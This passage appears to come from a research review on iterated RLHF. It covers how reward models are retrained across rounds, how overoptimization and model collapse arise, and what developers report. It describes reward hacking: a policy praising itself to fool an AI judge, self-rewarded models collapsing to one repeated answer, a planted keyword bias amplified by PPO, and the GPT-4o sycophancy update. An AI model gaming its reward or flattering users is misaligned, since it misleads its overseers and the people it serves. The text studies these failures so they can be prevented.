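In the last loop, the share never rises much above 1.3%. The same mixture would also hold back a response that deserved its extra point, so the reference data limit both improvement and exploitation.

Model collapse predicts that rare outputs tend to vanish under recursive training without selection, but selection makes them common if the reward model overrates them. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model trains on a teacher model's scores for the student's own responses. Pathological responses were rare at first, but the teacher's scores favored them, so training amplified them. Training recovered from the collapse when the researchers masked these responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports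 something similar when the scores come from a preference reward model instead of a teacher. Patterns that the reward model favored spread to most responses, and external benchmark scores eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested selection with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward targeted no particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the generator's output became steadily less balanced. Adding real images kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward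 still rose before leveling off.

The second test is the closer parallel to an exploit, because selection acted on a quirk of the classifier that nobody had meant to reward. However, neither the test nor the theorem involves retraining the classifier, so they show how a policy responds to a fixed reward but not whether new comparisons would correct that reward.

### When several models share a loop

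In a loop with one model, more human selection always helps if the selection follows the reward the developer cares about. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that also train on each other's outputs, with each training set mixing real data, unselected synthetic data and human-selected synthetic data. They proved that the pair settles at a stable point under conditions like those in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. A large enough share of real data keeps the training data from changing too much between rounds.

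They then asked what happens to one model's average reward at the stable point if it trains on slightly more selected data. The effect is proportional to

g · S · h

Here g is the change in the model's parameters that would raise its reward fastest, and h is the change that the selected data push it towards. The matrix S accounts for the other model's reaction and how that reaction feeds back through the shared data. Even if h points in a good direction, S can turn it into a bad one.

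In the paper's example, g = (1, 0) and h = (1, −1), so the selected data initially push the reward up. The matrix S, with rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 4), turns h into (−0.5, −2.5), and the reward falls. However, the example violates the theorem's assumption that the pair of models reaches the stable point, because one component of any deviation from that point grows by a factor of 1.64 each time the models retrain on each other's outputs. If the matrix that carries influence from the first model to the second instead has rows (−1/7, 3/7) and (3/7, 5/7), the loop does converge and h becomes (−1, −5), so more selection still lowers the reward.

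Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. They simulated people's preferences with a rule that favored warm colors for one model and cool colors for the other. The first model trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half selected, and they then added 2,000 more selected images. This raised its reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. The addition also cut the share of real images from 50% to 40%, so the comparison changed both the amount of selected data and the proportion of real data. They also tested two small language models, one trained to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Training each model only on the other's data barely changed its reward on its own task.

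The result applies most directly to developers who train on responses selected by another model's users, and only loosely to a policy and its reward model, which do different jobs and don't imitate each other's outputs. It still suggests that feedback which improves a model in one round can make it worse once the rest of the loop has changed in response.

### Fresh labels on a shrinking set of responses

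Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and used models to generate the labels. In iterated RLHF with human comparisons, the policy generates the inputs and people label them. The same regression shows how much this difference matters.

If people label the inputs afresh in every generation, label noise doesn't build up. Under replacement, each model's error comes only from its own labels, so it stays at the first model's level. Under accumulation, the noise averages out, and after ten generations the error is a tenth of the first model's.

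Now suppose the reward depends on one feature of the responses, and the feature's variance halves each round as the policy concentrates and its responses become more alike. The squared error in a fitted weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its feature, because labelers' judgments provide little information about the effect of a feature that hardly varies. By round 10, the variance is 1/512 of its original value. Under replacement, the reward model's squared error on the original range of responses is therefore about 512 times what it was in round 1. Its error on the current policy's responses hasn't changed, because the badly estimated feature hardly varies there. Under accumulation, the early rounds still supply most of the evidence, and the squared error on the original range is about half of what it was in round 1.

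| Loop | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the previous model, inputs fixed | 10 | 1.55 |
| Fresh human labels, inputs fixed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fresh human labels, variance halving each round | 512 | 0.5 |

The table gives the squared error in the tenth generation as a multiple of the error in the first, measured on the original range of inputs. The first row comes from the published theorems, and the other two follow from standard least-squares formulas. The halving is an arbitrary assumption, so the 512 is not a forecast. The comparison shows that narrowing can hurt a reward model more than recycled labels do, even when every label is fresh and has only random error. It also shows why a developer who tests the reward model only on the latest responses might not notice the damage.

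These figures assume random label errors and a reward model that can represent the true reward, so they leave out labelers' shared mistakes and the effects of misspecification.

### When the model supplies the labels

Developers often replace human labelers with a language model. If the same outside model judges every round, its habits stay fixed and its errors don't accumulate from one generation to the next, but the policy can still learn to exploit those errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents act in, found that the policy could get higher scores from an AI judge by praising its own output. It based part of the reward on rule-based checks, which self-praise can't influence.

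The recursion comes closer to the original theory when the judge is the model being trained or learns from that model's outputs. In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The new model then writes and scores the responses for the next round. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls self-rewarding training the first widely noted example of a truly recursive training loop.

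In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop for four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the Llama model's internal representations of them became more alike. The researchers proved that the training gradient vanishes as those representations converge. A universal exploit causes a similar loss of contrast in reward-model data, but these results aren't evidence of growing error, because the gap also shrinks if the rejected responses improve, and a vanishing gradient stops training without making the model worse.

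One of their baselines shows an actual decline. It fine-tunes the model on the responses the model itself rated highest, which is close to Ferbach and colleagues' loop with the model as its own judge. The table gives the baseline's scores on three benchmarks where another language model grades the answers.

| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 8.73% | 9.04% | 9.58% | 8.82% | 6.63% |
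| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.01 | 5.06 | 4.48 |

By the fourth round, all three of the model's scores were lower than before the loop began. However, the Arena-Hard changes are close to that benchmark's margin of error, about one point either way.

Wang and colleagues' method takes the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst. The Llama model trained this way won 29.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. The method also trains a temporary "future" model to supply higher-quality chosen responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping old responses.

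In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared label sources more cleanly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with reinforcement learning. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if it agreed with the most common answer and 0 otherwise. In a parallel run, the reward depended on agreement with the correct answer instead.

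The two runs initially improved at a similar rate on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. The self-rewarded model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward and KL divergence from the original model jumped. After the collapse, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The model trained on correct answers kept improving on the same problems, so the difference in labels caused the collapse.

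The collapse happens because the reward depends on agreement among solutions, whether or not they are correct. If 60% of solutions to a problem give one wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a majority vote will usually reward the wrong answer, and training will make it more common. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem gets the highest possible reward. On two smaller problem sets, self-rewarding at its peak matched training on correct answers, but on one of them accuracy also collapsed after more than two passes through the data. The researchers suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop early.

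Stability also depends on how training uses a self-generated signal. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that maximizing a model's certainty about its own answers first raised accuracy and then led to collapse, while using certainty only to weight responses relative to one another kept training stable.

Retraining a judge on data generated within the training loop can still be better than freezing it. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a policy learned to exploit a fixed language-model judge. Retraining the judge on data from the loop substantially reduced this exploitation, although progress leveled off after several rounds. A modest amount of real verification data, added later, led to further gains.

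### Which predictions carry over

The linear growth of error under replacement doesn't apply to iterated RLHF with fresh human labels. It becomes relevant as models take over the labeling, but even a small share of human labels stops the growth. Suppose people label 10% of each generation's data, the previous model labels the rest, and both cover the same inputs. Each generation then inherits 90% of its predecessor's error, and the total variance is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, which levels off at about 5.3 times the first generation's. If people label half the data, it levels off at about 1.3 times. These limits apply only to random errors. If training pushes the policy toward the judge's mistakes, the remaining error can do far more damage than its average size suggests.

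The advice to keep old data also applies to iterated RLHF, but for a different reason. In model collapse, old data preserve labels that no model made, whereas in iterated RLHF they preserve comparisons of responses that the policy has stopped producing. The limit of 1.645 does not carry over, because the benefit of keeping old data depends on how much the early responses varied and whether people judged them correctly.

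Rare responses can disappear from the comparisons, as they do in model collapse, and selection can remove them much faster than chance. When the policy generates 1,000 samples per generation, chance alone takes about 690 generations to halve the expected share of pairs that differ in a given feature, while a single round of RLHF can halve it. But selection can also make a rare exploit common enough for people to compare and mark down, and plain recursion has no mechanism for this.

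None of these theorems implies that overoptimization must grow from round to round when the labels are fresh, so they are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that it usually shrank. In that study, a gold model that did not learn from the policy labeled new responses in every round. Because no labels were recycled, any compounding could only have come from the narrowing of the responses or from what the policy carried over between rounds.

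## Experiments that retrain the reward model over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether overoptimization compounds. In simulations, they separately varied the training data, the reward model and the policy's starting point, and measured gold reward throughout four rounds. Overoptimization shrank in most settings but got worse when each round continued from the previous policy, and no setting eliminated it.

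### How the experiment worked

All the prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The starting policy was a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, fine-tuned on one part of the dataset. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled one comparison for each of 1,000 prompts, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model, the proxy, trained on those comparisons. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps on separate prompts. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the proxy and the gold model.

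They ran most settings with eight random seeds, but used four for one setting, which trained on only the latest comparisons and restarted from the SFT policy. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one high-end GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18, which helps explain why the models are so small.

The KL penalty hardly restrained the policy. At a weight of 0.0001, it subtracts only 0.02 from the reward when the policy is 200 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling would have to pick from about 10^87 responses to move that far. The largest effects in the study appear at these distances, so a developer who stops training earlier should see smaller differences.

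To compare settings, Wolf and colleagues pooled the measurements from all seeds and averaged the gold reward within bands of KL divergence. The averages at high KL may therefore come only from seeds whose policies drifted that far.

### The gap between proxy and gold reward

When the researchers kept all comparisons and restarted from the SFT policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. The policy also reached a higher gold reward for the same KL divergence. The gains shrank with each round, and most methods plateaued after three.

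The gains could have flattened even if errors had not begun to compound. Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds predicts diminishing returns with equally reliable reward models, with the fourth round adding only about 42% as much as the second. The formula describes a policy that keeps moving away from its starting point, so it applies only loosely to one that restarts each round.

Average scores can hide errors in the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of samples. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that two reward models count as equal if one's scores are a shifted or stretched copy of the other's. They then compared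 pairs of scores using a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(gold, gold′) + average k(proxy, proxy′) − 2 · average k(gold, proxy)

If the two distributions match, the terms cancel and MMD² is zero. Suppose that the gold model scores half of the responses +1 and half −1, while the proxy scores nine-tenths of them +1/3 and the rest −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the proxy only separates the worst tenth from the rest. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average is 0.568 for pairs of gold scores, 0.821 for pairs of proxy scores and 0.552 for pairs with one of each, so MMD² is about 0.28.

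MMD fell at first as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL in every round, and rose fastest in the first. Poor coverage far from the training data would produce this pattern. Retraining slowed the loss of reliability but did not prevent it.

MMD can also miss serious errors, because it ignores which score belongs to which response. If the gold model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical and MMD is zero, even though the rankings are opposite. Rescaling also removes any error that affects all responses equally, so an exploit present in every response could raise the proxy reward without raising MMD. A low MMD is therefore weak evidence that the two models agree, although a rise is good evidence that they disagree. Reward models trained only on the latest comparisons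 had consistently low MMD in round four, yet they led to lower gold reward than those trained on all comparisons.

### Which comparisons to keep

To compare ways of combining data, Wolf and colleagues started each round from the SFT policy and optimized it against only the newest reward model. In round four, they trained that reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons (replacement), on all 4,000 (accumulation, which they call concatenation), or on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from all rounds.

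Concatenation gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The methods had already ranked the same way in round two. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold reward became negative, while the fourth round's stayed positive with all three methods. The zero point is arbitrary, so the size of the fall matters more than the sign. According to the paper's introduction, concatenation dramatically outperforms the alternatives, but the results section describes a smaller advantage, in which the other two methods follow similar curves but don't quite match it.

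Replacement worked well, which counts against a strong version of the narrowing hypothesis. The fourth reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first, all from a single optimized policy, yet optimizing against it gave much better results. Over four rounds, moving the data closer to the policy's outputs evidently helped more than any loss of variety hurt. But this is the setting with only four seeds, and restarting from the SFT policy kept any lost variety from accumulating in the policy's weights.

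Sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using just the latest data. In round four, the sample contains about 250 comparisons from each round, so it gains breadth but loses three-quarters of the newest comparisons. These effects may partly cancel, which would make breadth look less valuable than it is. The same prompt can also appear more than once in the sample. A variant that used every prompt exactly once did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

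Concatenation avoids this tradeoff because it keeps all the newest comparisons and adds the older ones. But it also quadruples the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger datasets reduce overoptimization even in a single round. Separating the effect of quantity from that of breadth would have required a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from one policy. Aouad and colleagues' scaling relationship suggests that going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 would by itself raise the best attainable gain in gold reward by about 10%. The relationship covers only that peak, so it doesn't predict how much extra data would delay the collapse at high KL.

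Wolf and colleagues changed which comparisons the reward model used, but not how diverse the responses were within each round. Their results therefore support keeping old comparisons, but don't show how much of the benefit comes from coverage. Gauthier and colleagues' buffer experiment had the same confound, because the full history was also the larger dataset.

### Which reward model to optimize

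A developer can also carry information forward by keeping the earlier reward models. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the models so far did not significantly improve on using the newest one alone. Averaging their weights into a single model did about as well as averaging their scores, and takes less compute because only one reward model runs during policy training. All these methods performed similarly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats.

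Coste and colleagues had also found little benefit from averaging reward models within a single round. Their reward models all trained on the same data, whereas here each one trained on responses from a different policy. At this size, the greater variety among the reward models did not make averaging more helpful.

With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, every method improved. The biggest gains came from averaging scores and from worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest score from any of the reward models. By round four, both came close to the results of concatenation.

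Under worst-case optimization, a single reward model can block an exploit, but it can also block a good response by wrongly giving it a low score. This may be why the method worked better with more accurate reward models. Wolf and colleagues tested only two sizes of reward model, both far smaller than those developers use, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

### Where the policy starts

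Restarting from the SFT policy was the most reliable choice. Neither alternative achieved a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence than restarting with all comparisons kept. However, restarting forces the policy to relearn its improvements in every round within the same number of steps.

Continuing from the last policy produced the clearest case of compounding in the study. The policy overoptimized in rounds one and two, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Gold reward improved every round when training used the same sampled data but restarted from the SFT policy, so the starting point made the difference. The runs that continued from the last policy contradict the paper's general statement that the final round outperformed earlier rounds for all methods.

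It's less clear why the damage persisted from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues point to the policy's falling entropy. Another possible cause is that the overoptimized policy generates the responses compared in the next round, so the new reward model learns mostly to distinguish one bad response from another. Training a collapsed policy directly on the gold reward would help separate these explanations. If it still didn't recover, the main cause would be the policy rather than the retrained reward model.

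Wolf and colleagues call the in-between start linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI). With LITI, average gold reward improved steadily over four rounds but did not catch up with restarting from the SFT policy. Seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover, even though the average improved. LITI improved substantially with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds.

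An early failure therefore does more damage when the next round continues from the same policy, because it may ruin all the later rounds too. Restarting from the SFT policy limits the damage to one round. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters more for developers who don't restart.

### Larger studies of repeated retraining

Later work has not repeated all of these comparisons at a larger scale, but several studies address individual gaps. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using up to 200,000 simulated comparisons. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels. Each label was sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by that model's scores, so the lower-scoring response was sometimes labeled as preferred.

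Their "periodic RLHF" closely matches Wolf and colleagues' most reliable setting. After every 25,600 comparisons, it trains a new reward model on all the data so far and optimizes a policy restarted from its original weights. With the same number of comparisons, it did much better than offline RLHF, in which every comparison came from the starting policy. This shows that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The paper gives its win rates only as a graph, but it also states that more frequent retraining produces larger improvements.

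This comparison measures how good a policy can get, not how badly it fails if training continues. In the offline method, the researchers saved checkpoints during policy training and kept the one with the highest win rate on test prompts, which hides most overoptimization. Each period of periodic RLHF follows much the same procedure. As in Wolf and colleagues' study, the same simulated labeler also judged the final results.

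Asghari and colleagues also trained online versions, which update both models after every 64 comparisons and never restart. They report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Their training signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning minus one half. If one response is predicted to win with probability 0.7, it receives +0.2 and its opponent receives −0.2. Adding a small positive constant, say 0.05, changes these signals to +0.25 and −0.15. Adding the constant prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

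The adjustment changes the policy's updates but not the reward model's training rule. A policy that continues from round to round can therefore collapse for reasons other than a deteriorating reward model, so the failure of continued policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is harder to attribute to reward-model coverage.

Two studies retrained reward models in other ways. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on math problems against a fixed reward model dropped from 58% to below 52% on the MATH500 benchmark around step 120, as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model throughout training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. This prevented the collapse but barely raised peak accuracy. The updates were continuous, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over separate rounds. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward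 Models* (2025) ran two rounds and found that the reward model got slightly worse when it trained only on comparisons between the updated policy and its predecessor, without older preference data, while the policy's performance suffered less.

### Fifteen generations with human annotators

Wolf and colleagues used the same model as the labeler throughout, so their results leave open how a loop behaves with human labelers and with larger models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that Meta built for its social apps. Each version started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the main reward model was the same size. Trained annotators compared responses that were sampled from a pool of models or rewritten with special prompts. The developers trained new reward models on all batches of comparisons collected so far, then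 tested new versions of the chat model on randomly selected users for a week.

They also tested reward models from different dates on every batch of comparisons. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who judged responses in existing conversations. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
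|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model's accuracy fell sharply on the next batch, and training on that batch restored it. As new comparisons were added, accuracy on older batches hardly fell and sometimes rose. Nie and colleagues attribute this partly to annotation guidelines that changed very little between batches.

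If errors were compounding, accuracy on the next, unseen batch might fall with each new reward model. It was 57.2%, then 55.7%, then 61.9%. When annotators instead chatted with the model and judged its responses turn by turn, accuracy was 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6%. Three transitions are too few to establish a trend, but they show no steady decline. The batches may differ in users, prompts and product features, so changes in the policy may not account for all of the drop. Since every reward model was trained on accumulated data, the table doesn't show how replacing the old data would have affected the results.

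Overoptimization did appear in this loop. According to the reward model, version 12's responses beat its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with the usual 50–65%. On internal traffic, its win rate was 43.7%. Among real users, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, rose by 0.05%, and engagement depth, which measures how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. The previous version had increased breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

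The developers then capped the reward model's win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal target, and engagement improved again in versions 13 to 15. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and they reduced it by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix. The damage didn't carry over, but because the developers had noticed it and intervened, the recovery isn't evidence that retraining alone would have corrected the problem. Engagement is also an imperfect gold reward, since people may use a chatbot more without being better off.

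### When correct labels teach an exploit

Wolf and colleagues' study leaves out one kind of error that may be harder to fix by retraining. An undesirable feature can appear mainly in a policy's best responses, so even a labeler who dislikes it keeps choosing responses that contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a policy from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the policy's responses were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it.

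They then collected four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, asked GPT-4.1 to rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the best and worst response to each prompt. Only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. The pattern was similar with human annotators, at 36.05% and 1.31% respectively.

GPT-4.1 chose the response without the keyword "AI" in 79.4% of pairs with similar content, but the reward model scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. PPO then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion and claims that one gender is superior.

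More than 41% of pairs differed in the keyword, so a lack of contrast did not cause the blind spot. But the response with the keyword was preferred in over 99% of those pairs, because the keyword was correlated with response quality. Accumulating pairs across rounds would keep these misleading comparisons. Replacing old pairs each round would discard them, but new on-policy pairs can't expose the error once every response contains the keyword.

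Hahm and colleagues, citing Wolf and colleagues, tested iterated RLHF as a remedy and report that it couldn't fix the problem without lowering response quality. They had deliberately trained the policy to link the keyword with quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

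## What developers report, and how narrowing can be measured

Some AI developers have described how they retrain their reward models and what went wrong. They used human labelers and much larger models than those in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Few of their accounts include the measurements that would show whether a reward model's coverage is narrowing.

### Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022

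*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early detailed account from the AI company Anthropic. The team trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant on crowdworkers' comparisons, which they collected in three stages. The last column shows how often the final reward model agreed with held-out comparisons from each stage.

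| Stage | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

In each online iteration, the team mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained a new reward model, and then trained a new policy instead of continuing the last one. This resembles the setting Wolf and colleagues later found most reliable, which combines accumulating comparisons with a restart.

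Bai and colleagues adopted this loop because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the score gap predicts. Their reward models were well calibrated on the data as a whole, but picked the preferred response less often when both responses scored highly. The researchers' explanation was that good responses are harder to tell apart, were rare in the data, and have scores that are close together. New comparisons from an optimized policy address only the shortage of good responses in the data.

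"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" split its preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half to test how well a policy's gains held up. It then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign of overoptimization. Larger reward models were more robust.

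They also checked whether the online data helped only by making the dataset larger. They compared a policy whose reward model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons with one whose reward model was trained on the same total number, about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because the totals matched, this experiment separates the source of the comparisons from their number, which Wolf and colleagues' concatenation result could not do. They didn't test a policy based only on late comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the old ones helped.

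Bai and colleagues recognized that RLHF lowers a policy's entropy and could make the collected data less diverse. They partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different points in training and different iterations. They said only that this might make the data more diverse.

Coverage failed more visibly on harmful requests. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed mild displeasure. To collect the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two, which then continued the conversation. The reward model therefore learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but they contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The policy's harmlessness scores ended up at the upper edge of the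 range in the training data.

More rounds of the same labeling would not have closed this gap, because the instructions steered conversations away from the missing responses. The online stage also collected no comparisons of this kind. The team reduced the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

### Meta's successive versions of Llama 2

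Meta used a longer loop for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The team warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the newest policy, so they gathered such data before each new round of tuning. Annotators compared responses from two model variants at varying sampling temperatures, which made the pairs more diverse.

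Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, along with safety comparisons and public datasets. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data because it did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

The policy's training was narrower. Up to V4, the team used only rejection sampling, in which the latest model wrote several responses to each prompt and the team fine-tuned the next version on the highest-scoring one. V3, trained only on V2's samples, improved overall but got worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming lines in poems. The team then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvements, but gave no figures.

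Suppose V1's best poem for a prompt scores 0.8 and V2's best scores 0.6. A policy trained only on V2's samples learns from the weaker poem, even if the reward model ranks the two correctly. Pooling samples from both versions brings back the better one. The regression is therefore evidence that a narrow set of *policy* training examples can erase a skill. It provides little evidence of forgetting in the reward model, which had access to the older comparisons.

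Touvron and colleagues also checked for overoptimization by scoring the policy with a second, more general reward model trained on public datasets. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward model, and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped. However, their own model had also trained on public data, so the two may have shared some errors.

When a round had several candidate models, the team first compared them by the latest reward model's scores and later had people evaluate the major versions. Screening by proxy reward is the kind of outer selection that Krueger and colleagues warn about, although human evaluation limited its influence here.

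### Retraining in recent technical reports

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a critic that keeps learning throughout reinforcement learning. On tasks without verifiable answers, such as creative writing, the language model acts as its own critic and compares its responses using written rubrics, some of which target known forms of reward hacking. The developers first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, they continuously updated it on the current policy's responses to tasks with verifiable answers.

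This keeps the critic's data close to the current policy and bases the labels on something other than the critic's opinion. But the new data don't cover the prompts where the critic's judgment matters most. If the policy learns to flatter readers in its creative writing, checking its answers to math problems won't reveal it. Tang and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee for prompts that never occur in the critic's training data, so the critic's accuracy on them depends on how well it generalizes. The developers say that gains on verifiable tasks improve the critic's judgment elsewhere, but the report's account of reinforcement learning includes no comparison with a frozen critic.

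That account also omits how often the critic is updated and whether the original preference data and earlier responses stay in the training mix, both of which matter for carryover. The report does describe hand-selected examples that the developers mix in to prevent forgetting, but these train the policy rather than the critic.

The successor, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes extending language-model judges to coding, search and other agent tasks, using several alternative rubrics to make any single preference signal harder to exploit. Its reinforcement learning section doesn't describe retraining the judges, so it's unclear whether they change as the policy does.

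*CharacterFlywheel* is more informative, since its published accuracy figures let an outsider check for forgetting. Kimi K2's report doesn't allow this.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on April 25, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later.

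The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

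Changing the balance between signals can cause such a shift even if none of them becomes less accurate. In an invented example, a flattering response gets 0.3 less than a frank one from the primary reward and 0.7 more from user ratings. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.1 if user ratings make up 20% of it, but raises it by 0.1 if they make up 40%. If 20% of responses are flattering at the start and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, that share falls to about 8% at the exact optimum in the first case and rises to about 40% in the second.

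OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B tests were also not fully independent of the training reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, both training and testing will favor it.

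The case shows how feedback from deployment can weaken an existing safeguard, but it doesn't establish that errors compounded over rounds. OpenAI describes a single update with several changes. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't compare sycophancy across them or report whether each new reward model overrated flattery more than the last. It also doesn't say whether it used ratings from the rollout in later training, which could have carried the error forward after the old model returned.

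### Testing every reward model on every round

A developer can look for narrowing by testing every reward model on held-out comparisons from every round, much as Nie and colleagues did with their batches. The table below uses invented figures to show how to read the results. Each row is a reward model, and each column is a held-out set of 1,000 comparisons.

| Reward model | Round 1 comparisons | Round 2 comparisons | Round 3 comparisons | Round 4 comparisons |
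|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74% | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| Round 2 | 73% | 72% | 58% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 67% | 71% | 71% | 53% |
| Round 4 | 60% | 66% | 70% | 70% |

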